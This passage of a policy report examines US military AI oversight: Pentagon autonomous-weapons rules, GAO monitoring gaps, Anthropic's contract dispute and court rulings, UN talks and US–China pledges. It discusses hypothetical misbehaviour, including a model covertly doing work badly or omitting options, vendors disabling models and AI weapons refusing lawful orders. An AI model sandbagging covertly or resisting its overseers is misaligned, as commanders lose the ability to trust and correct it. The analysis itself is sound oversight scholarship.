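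The first figure is not necessarily bad news, because a team that has identified a risk can address it. The answers on monitoring are more worrying. Monitoring is how the armed forces would discover that a system no longer works as it did in tests, and an official who helps to build the system should know who will monitor it. However, some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines.

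Ten projects are also too few to conclude much about the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, said, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." Directive 3000.09 is stronger because it requires a monitoring plan before a new autonomous weapon passes senior review. But the directive would not cover several kinds of project in the GAO's sample, such as surveillance software, so the memo is the main safeguard for those projects.

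By February 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised under the under secretary for research.

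This affects weapons directly, because the directive requires any AI in them to be consistent with that same plan. The directive also makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for setting data collection standards and overseeing realistic tests. The Arms Control Association reported that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The checks behind the directive could therefore become much weaker without any change to its text.

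The GAO argued that filling the posts would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. Officials from four parts of the department said that, while the council responsible for collaboration was not meeting, they had faced problems that more collaboration could have eased. A project team that has to work out for itself how to test an AI system will probably take longer than one that can ask somebody.

### Function or technology, fixed text or regular review

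The directive's definitions depend on what a weapon does rather than the technology it uses. They cover a weapon that selects and attacks targets whether it uses simple radar homing or a neural network, which is why the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon needed little change in 2023.

The directive's testing rules are more closely tied to one kind of technology, weapons with a fixed list of modes such as search, track and fire. After a weapon's initial tests, the testing office can order further tests of each new "operating state" (a record of what the system is doing) and of changes in how the system moves between states. A weapon with 20 modes has 380 possible moves from one mode to another (20 × 19), and testers could work through all of them. An agent built on a language model has no such list, because each new order or report can lead to different behaviour. Testers would have to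 sample its behaviour and would miss some of it.

Rules based on the job a system does also have a weakness, because a rule about the final choice of target covers less of what matters as software takes over more of the work before that choice. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would address this by regulating "high-consequence" uses, which include lethal targeting, cyber operations and nuclear command. Responsible Statecraft reports that senior officials would have to approve such uses and notify Congress. The bill would cover an AI agent that draws up a target list, even if the agent is not considered a weapon.

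The Pentagon already has this kind of rule for software development. Since September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule depends on what the code does, not which model wrote it, so a better model does not make it obsolete. Developers must also record which models and versions they used.

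Regular review helps where a rule depends on technology, but an annual review of the directive is not a review of each weapon. If a supplier released a new model every three months and the Pentagon adopted each one promptly, about four would enter service between annual reviews. The AWARE Act would require a new risk assessment every year and whenever a supplier updates the underlying model.

The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what officials approved. It is important that the comparison is with the approved version and not the previous one. Suppose each monthly update changes a system's decision in 5% of cases, chosen at random. No single update looks substantial. After a year, the share of cases in which at least one update has changed the decision is

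1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

An engineer who compared each version only with the previous one would not see this. To measure how far the current version differs from the approved one, someone has to keep the approved version and run both on the same cases. That work belongs to the monitoring that three of the GAO's ten officials did not know about.

Some rules should not change as machines improve. If officials restrict a weapon because it confuses tractors with tanks, they can reasonably relax the restriction once it stops doing so. But a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons also rests on the view that people should make that decision, however accurate the machine is. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits" of letting AI make them. The Senate committee's bill would also forbid AI to decide to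 launch a nuclear weapon, though it would not forbid AI to help choose nuclear targets.

Permanent limits of this kind are safer in law than in a directive that one administration can rewrite in 90 days. Technical requirements are better in guidance that officials can update. But such a law is hard to pass. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House approved its version of the defence bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but a vote to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier. In mid-November the two chambers still had not agreed on a bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran.

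### Planning for much more capable AI

NSPM-11 requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and directs agencies to prioritize research on these qualities. Its definitions are closely related to long-term concerns about AI. *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. *Robustness* includes performing well outside a system's intended conditions. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action.

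That last definition covers only part of what people lose when they lose control. Someone who can correct a system but cannot predict it may learn of a mistake only after a strike. The directive has a similar gap. It requires that people can switch off deployed AI that shows unintended behaviour, but somebody first has to recognise the behaviour as unintended. This is easy when a drone flies into a wall, but harder when a very capable system recommends a plan its commander would not have thought of, because the plan could be a mistake or better than the commander's own. Greater capability would make this problem worse even if the off switch always worked.

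Congress has asked the Pentagon to think about such systems in advance. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required a steering committee on advanced AI and a report to lawmakers. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, noted that the act gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It feared the committee's busy senior members might pass the work to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfied Congress and put off the harder policy questions. LawAI also saw some encouraging signs, but no report or policy from the committee appeared to be public by early December 2026.

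The concern is realistic. A related body, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the officials who organised its meetings had other priorities. The GAO found that the council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and warned that it could lapse again.

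## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon writes its own rules on autonomous weapons and can change them. A company that supplies AI can add limits in its contract, as Anthropic did with its Claude models. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the last two of these limits, and punished the company for refusing.

### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on documents from both sides. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

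By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo, which also set up Agent Network, required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

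Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

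Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic replied that no "amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

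The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. According to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*, no American company had publicly received this designation before. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the letter as covering only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, a much narrower scope than Hegseth had announced. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the military had replaced them.

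### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

The law in the case before Judge Lin concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a military system. A Pentagon memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. But the government backed away from this claim, because Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test first. The government also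 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court found it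 sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The government no longer claimed in either case that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The rulings differ mainly on whether the law requires a hostile motive or only the ability to shape what a model will do.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings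 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a prediction, and Anthropic's case was still open in late November.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon became public around the time of Anthropic's expulsion. In July OpenAI published principles covering its existing defence work. They rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last restriction appears to go further than anything Anthropic had insisted on.

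OpenAI's stated limits are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's demand for unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon may consider them a restatement of existing law and policy, or it may have kept the right to decide when a use violates them. The principles are OpenAI's own description of its contracts, so they do not establish whether OpenAI won the terms that the Pentagon refused Anthropic. Their wording also leaves room for dispute, because a model that draws up a target list for an autonomous weapon might not count as "directing" it. In an internal post that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in the OpenAI deal "safety theater", though he later apologised for the post's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

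### The government's case

Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a weapon, and courts can punish officers who break the law, but none of them chose Anthropic's managers. If a supplier may forbid one lawful use as unwise, it could later forbid another, such as helping a particular ally. The military would then have to plan around the views of each company's current leaders.

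Even a narrow limit can cause trouble in combat. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if the military needed an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic denies seeking any part in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence of restrictions beyond the usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement could not work for an autonomous air-defence weapon such as the Patriot in automatic mode, because its crew may have only a minute to decide.

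In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, that Lin had given too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. He argued that a company may decline the government's business but should not control lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. The appeals court had made a related point in April when it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

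This is a strong case for buying from another supplier, but a much weaker one for barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. In her March ruling, Lin wrote that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude" (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*).

### Anthropic's case

Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposed limits on weapons use came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. An aircraft manufacturer similarly sets a maximum speed for its planes without claiming authority over the air force. Anthropic had tested Claude and did not think the model could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people who had no say in the contract.

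Anthropic argues that a use of AI for surveillance can be lawful only because legislators never imagined it. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy phone location records and read public posts. Analysts could combine these for a few hundred people, but an AI system could do it for the whole country, and laws written with analysts in mind might not stop it.

An "all lawful uses" clause would cover autonomous weapons that pass senior review, because Directive 3000.09 already permits them. What counts as lawful can also change. A Biden administration policy memorandum came with a framework that prohibited certain national security uses of AI. EPIC points out that Trump's NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum without providing a similar framework. A supplier that accepts every lawful use therefore also accepts whatever a later administration permits within the statutes. The government can answer that this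 is how democratic control is supposed to work, and that Congress can pass a law if it disagrees.

Better models would weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which Amodei based on what "today's technology" can do, but would strengthen its objection to surveillance, because a system that makes fewer mistakes can watch more people more closely. Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so a more reliable Claude would not necessarily end the dispute.

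### The termination clause in NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive, made the Pentagon's position general policy. It directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy section. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its summary *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

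Officials may end a contract "for default or for convenience". In general, default means that the contractor failed to do what it promised, and it can then be liable for the government's costs. Convenience means that the government no longer wants the work, and it normally pays for work already done. A company that openly negotiated a limit and kept to its contract would have a good defence against a claim of default, but little protection against termination for convenience.

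The policy section also calls for contract terms ensuring that no company has the ability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. A remote off switch would clearly violate such terms. A customer's written promise not to build autonomous weapons with a model might not, because it gives the company a legal claim but no way to stop the model from running. Training a model to refuse certain tasks falls between these two cases.

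Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no waiver for a supplier that an agency cannot easily replace. Officials still have some discretion, because they must decide what counts as a pattern and whether the conduct was repeated. OpenAI published its own limits a month after the memorandum and was still describing them as part of its Pentagon contracts. That suggests the government does not treat every limit as grounds for termination, or at least has not acted on these. The clause could still discourage a company from proposing any limit, because the company cannot know how officials will use their discretion.

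### Dependence on a few developers

In March, Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. The military kept using it in the Iran campaign after Hegseth had called Anthropic a threat. As of 11 September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was later than Trump's six-month deadline, although the court cases may have slowed the change. The Pentagon could apparently replace its only classified AI supplier in seven or eight months, which is very slow during a war, even though it is quick for military procurement.

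Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Officials discussed cooperation on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and by 1 December the company had opened a new version to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some organisations in an earlier trial had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. The organisations counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many were fixed. Still, a government that needs such a tool has a reason to work with Anthropic even if it dislikes the company's politics.

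Having several suppliers protects the government, but it also weakens any limit that one of them sets. Suppose each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing a particular use, and they decide independently. With one supplier, the use goes ahead half the time. With four, all of them refuse only

0.5^4 ≈ 6%

of the time, so the military can find a willing supplier in about 94% of cases. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it could not keep AI out of them.

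More capable models could increase this dependence if one developer pulled far ahead, because switching would then mean accepting a much worse model. The military would also find that developer's limits harder to refuse. If several developers stayed close together, or the government trained a good model of its own, dependence would shrink even as models improved.

### Whose instructions the model follows

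A contract sets out what people may do with a model, but training shapes how the model responds to their requests. The developer finishes most of that training before a commander uses the model. If the commander then gives an order that the developer trained the model to refuse, the developer's earlier choice prevails, even though nobody from the company is present.

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. An open refusal is fairly easy to deal with because the user knows about it. It would be more dangerous if a model appeared to comply but did the work badly, or left out an option its training had discouraged. There is no public evidence that Claude did this to the Pentagon.

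The danger would grow as people gave AI agents broader goals and saw fewer of the agents' choices. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it was still unpredictable (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Since the government concedes that other models share this problem, replacing Anthropic does not solve it. Even a supplier that accepts every lawful use can deliver a model that behaves in ways neither it nor the Pentagon intended.

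The government could train its own models and choose what they refuse to do. That would remove the company's influence, but nobody outside the chain of command would have any say over what the system will do.

### Aguirre's dilemma about obedience

Aguirre's dilemma is that a weapon that can refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones, while one that never refuses removes a human check.

The first half of the dilemma depends partly on accuracy. Suppose a system receives 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful. It refuses nine of the ten, but it also mistakenly refuses 1% of the lawful orders, or about 100. Only about 8% of its refusals are then justified, and officers will soon treat a refusal as a malfunction. If a better system also refuses nine of the unlawful orders but only 0.01% of the lawful ones, or about one, roughly 90% of its refusals are justified. Greater capability could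 make refusal much more useful.

But whether an order is lawful often depends on facts that the system gets from the people giving the order. A commander who wants to bomb a school can label it a barracks. A system that relied on the outdated records about the Minab school would have had no reason to refuse that strike. Refusal works best against orders that are unlawful as stated, such as an order to kill prisoners.

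The second half of the dilemma gets worse as machines replace people. If an atrocity needs 100 soldiers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%.

One refusal may not prevent the killing, but it can delay it and leave a witness. Soldiers under the same pressure do not decide independently, so the chance that at least one refuses is lower than it would be if they did. A hundred copies of one model, however, might all make the same choice. If each had a 5% chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal would then be only 5%. Whoever trains the model could also remove the tendency to refuse from every copy at once, which no commander can do to an army.

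A system could decline an order without resisting it. It would stop, record its reasons and pass the order to a person, but would not hide information, sabotage the operation or prevent someone else from carrying it out. The military would still make the final decision, so a wrongful refusal would delay an order but not block it. Air defence would probably need an exception, because the delay could be fatal. Congress could write the list of orders to refuse, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary would set it alone.

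Whether this compromise works depends on who receives the refused order. If it goes back to the commander who gave it, the refusal only delays it. It has to go to someone who can reject it, such as a military lawyer outside that commander's authority. Armed forces would have to keep such people even when machines could fight without them.

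## UN talks and US–China pledges on human control

Anthropic's limits applied only to its own models, and the Pentagon's directive applies only to American forces, so limiting the autonomous weapons of rival armies requires an agreement between their governments. Diplomats have been discussing one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no protocol sets specific rules for them. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a new protocol.

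### From expert meetings to a draft text

Governments held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*) and then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In November 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2025). An "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a political declaration, and the group was not to prejudge which.

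It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. States asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it also needed all of the following summer. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, during which it set dates for 2026 and settled a few other decisions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

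GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Pentagon's definition mentions only selecting and engaging. Because the draft adds "identify," a government could argue that it doesn't cover a weapon that only chooses among possible targets people have already identified.

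Both definitions would cover the Russian drone that apparently picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia, but neither would cover a drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot has marked. The draft probably wouldn't cover Maven either, unless an army connected it to weapons that fire without anyone's approval.

In January, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained to observers how the draft had changed (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Delegations debated the draft again in March (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

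That consensus came only after American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check any target identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. The requirement could have covered targeting software as well as weapons. It might not have achieved much without a standard for the check, since even the 20-second checks reported in Gaza could have met it. But states could have tightened a weak requirement later, and now they would first have to reopen the question of whether to require a check at all.

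### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty looked strong before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them members of the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

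The 163 states that voted for the resolution make up about 84% of the UN's members, but such a vote commits a government to very little. The 66 states that were ready to negotiate on a particular text showed more commitment, but they were just over half of the CCW's members. Neither majority could decide the result in Geneva, because the CCW works by consensus.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding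 agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or said they were ready to accept one, though this does not show which weapons they would agree to give up.

Russia started a dispute over observers' rights on the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats told reporters that Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. Diplomats also told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

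But the United States did not want a binding treaty either. Before the conference, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) predicted that both countries would resist negotiations. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch criticised an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate, and said that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months. Russia objected so openly that no other opponent had to use its veto, so the conference did not establish whether the United States or the United Kingdom would have blocked a binding mandate alone.

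The talks ended before dawn on 21 November. States gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding. The group will again work by consensus and can also recommend the instrument's legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, who runs an advocacy group on international law, called it "pushing the can down the road", according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots but no firm*.

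The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just the elements of one. But a state that dislikes the result in 2028 can block the text, its legal status or both.

According to the Guardian, the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is true only if one excludes a 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions that deals mainly with clearing up after a war. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions gave up on the CCW and made their own treaty in 2008. Some observers now recommend a separate treaty for autonomous weapons too.

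The cause of the deadlock would remain as autonomous weapons improve, and would probably grow stronger. The better a country's autonomous weapons become, the more it loses by accepting limits on them, and the consensus rule lets the countries with the most to lose block any agreement.

### Two American–Chinese pledges

The United States and China can reach agreements without the other 126 countries in the UN talks. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024. The White House said afterwards that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, although the Chinese foreign ministry did not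 immediately answer questions.

The agreement was narrow, and both governments published an account of it. It included no inspections, and reporters could not tell whether it would lead to further talks. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The agreement also did not cover the many ways AI could influence a nuclear decision that a person still makes.

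The second understanding covers more, but its content is much less certain. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

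These statements would have very different effects. If people must be involved in "any" military decision, a drone may not choose its own target, and a Patriot battery may not fire in automatic mode. If people need only be involved in launching a "major military operation", the understanding would allow almost everything. People decided to attack Iran in February 2026, so under that reading, software could have chosen all of the thousands of targets that followed.

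Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). The White House did not respond to Frudd's request for more detail. In Geneva the same week, American diplomats said the leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, which is weaker than saying they had agreed on it.

The reports by Frudd and The Straits Times, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, quote no Chinese official on the matter. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. So the public evidence shows that American officials describe an understanding, but not that China describes the same one.

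Bessent has also worked with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on a dialogue through which each country could warn the other of AI-related threats, according to Mint. It would be the obvious place to define "major" and "involved". The two governments could start by answering a few questions in writing, such as whether an officer who starts a swarm and then loses contact with it has been involved in its attacks.

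More capable AI would affect the two pledges differently. Decisions to use nuclear weapons are rare, so a head of government can make them personally even when very capable AI is available. But armed forces make thousands of ordinary military decisions each day. As AI takes over more of these, the promise that a person is always involved will either slow the armed forces down or mean less and less.

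### Practice for governing advanced AI

In 2020, Aguirre argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because it would give governments practice before they had to deal with general AI. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) similarly connects rules for these weapons to the later governance of AI.

The argument has two parts. The first is that work on a treaty gives diplomats, officers and engineers practice in defining an AI system in law, testing it and checking that others keep their promises. They keep these skills even if the treaty is weak. The second is that a treaty could set a precedent for states giving up a useful application of AI because it is too dangerous. Setting this precedent depends much more on the result.

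The talks have given states some practice in negotiating rules for AI. Delegations that could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was now have a common description, and many officials have had to think about what human control requires. But the first meeting was in 2014, and states did not reach agreed elements until 2026. Large language models did not exist when states created the expert group, and by its final session the Pentagon was using them in its operations against Iran. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the conference, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." If states took as long to agree on rules for advanced AI, the rules would describe systems that were no longer in use.

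Failure can also set a precedent, because if the group produces nothing in 2028, governments may conclude that military AI can't be restrained, and companies may stop preparing for rules. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre also works, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

However, a failure in the CCW would not necessarily be evidence about AI. The same forum failed to agree on rules for cluster munitions, which contain no AI. It may instead show that states should not leave a contested rule to a body in which every state has a veto.

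Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW would solve that problem, but the major powers might not join. Such a treaty could still discourage autonomous weapons by making them disreputable, as campaigners hope. But only a few countries have companies that can build the most capable AI systems, and a treaty on advanced AI would do little about the danger without those countries, however many others signed it. Experience in making treaties without the major powers would therefore be poor preparation for negotiating one on advanced AI.

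A badly written rule might do more harm than no rule. Suppose states ban weapons that identify, select and attack targets without intervention, and require only that somebody approve each strike. An army could comply by adding an approval button to a system that recommends thousands of targets a day. The rule would shift investment from autonomous weapons to these systems, which are also dangerous, and give armies a legal justification for using them. It could also make air defence less effective if it allowed no exception for incoming missiles. Later negotiators on advanced AI might copy this approval requirement, because it would be the only kind of human control that states had ever agreed on.

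This is a reason to write the rule carefully. The ICRC's proposal, which avoids part of the problem, would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others. Better technology might eventually make the ban on unpredictable weapons irrelevant for many systems. The ban on targeting people would be the more useful precedent for advanced AI, because it would apply however accurate the machines became.

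### Checking software

A serious objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos on satellite photographs, but a drone that can choose a target can look identical to one that can't, because the difference is in the software. Even if inspectors examined every drone a country had and found no forbidden program, the army could install one the same evening. This matters because a government that suspects cheating has a strong incentive to cheat as well.

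Some checks are possible after an attack. Ukrainian investigators could read the software of the Zaporizhzhia drones, but a state that expected this would probably encrypt its drones' software. A treaty could instead require each weapon to keep a protected record of who chose the target and when. But inspectors would need access to those records, and armies are reluctant to show outsiders how their weapons make decisions.

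The objection also affects how much experience with autonomous weapons would carry over to more advanced AI. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can partly track. The United States already restricts which chips China may buy, and in November it tightened the rules on renting computing power through data centres abroad, The Straits Times reported. An agreement to limit training could therefore be easier to check than one on drones. Once a model has been trained, however, people can copy and modify it like any other software. Experience with autonomous weapons would therefore help governments check how others use advanced AI, but would help much less in checking who is building it.

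### Whether a ban is attainable

Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), share many of the campaigners' worries but doubt that a complete ban is achievable, and call for transparency and regulation instead. They worry most that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war, because fewer of the attacker's own citizens die. Greater accuracy would not solve this problem, even if the weapons never hit a civilian.

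The review conference supports their doubt. Three major arms producers opposed binding rules of any kind, and battlefield jamming keeps making autonomy more useful to armies. But the leading campaigners no longer ask for a complete ban. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, an army could keep missile interceptors and possibly drones that attack only tanks. States might accept these limits even if they would never give up all autonomous weapons.

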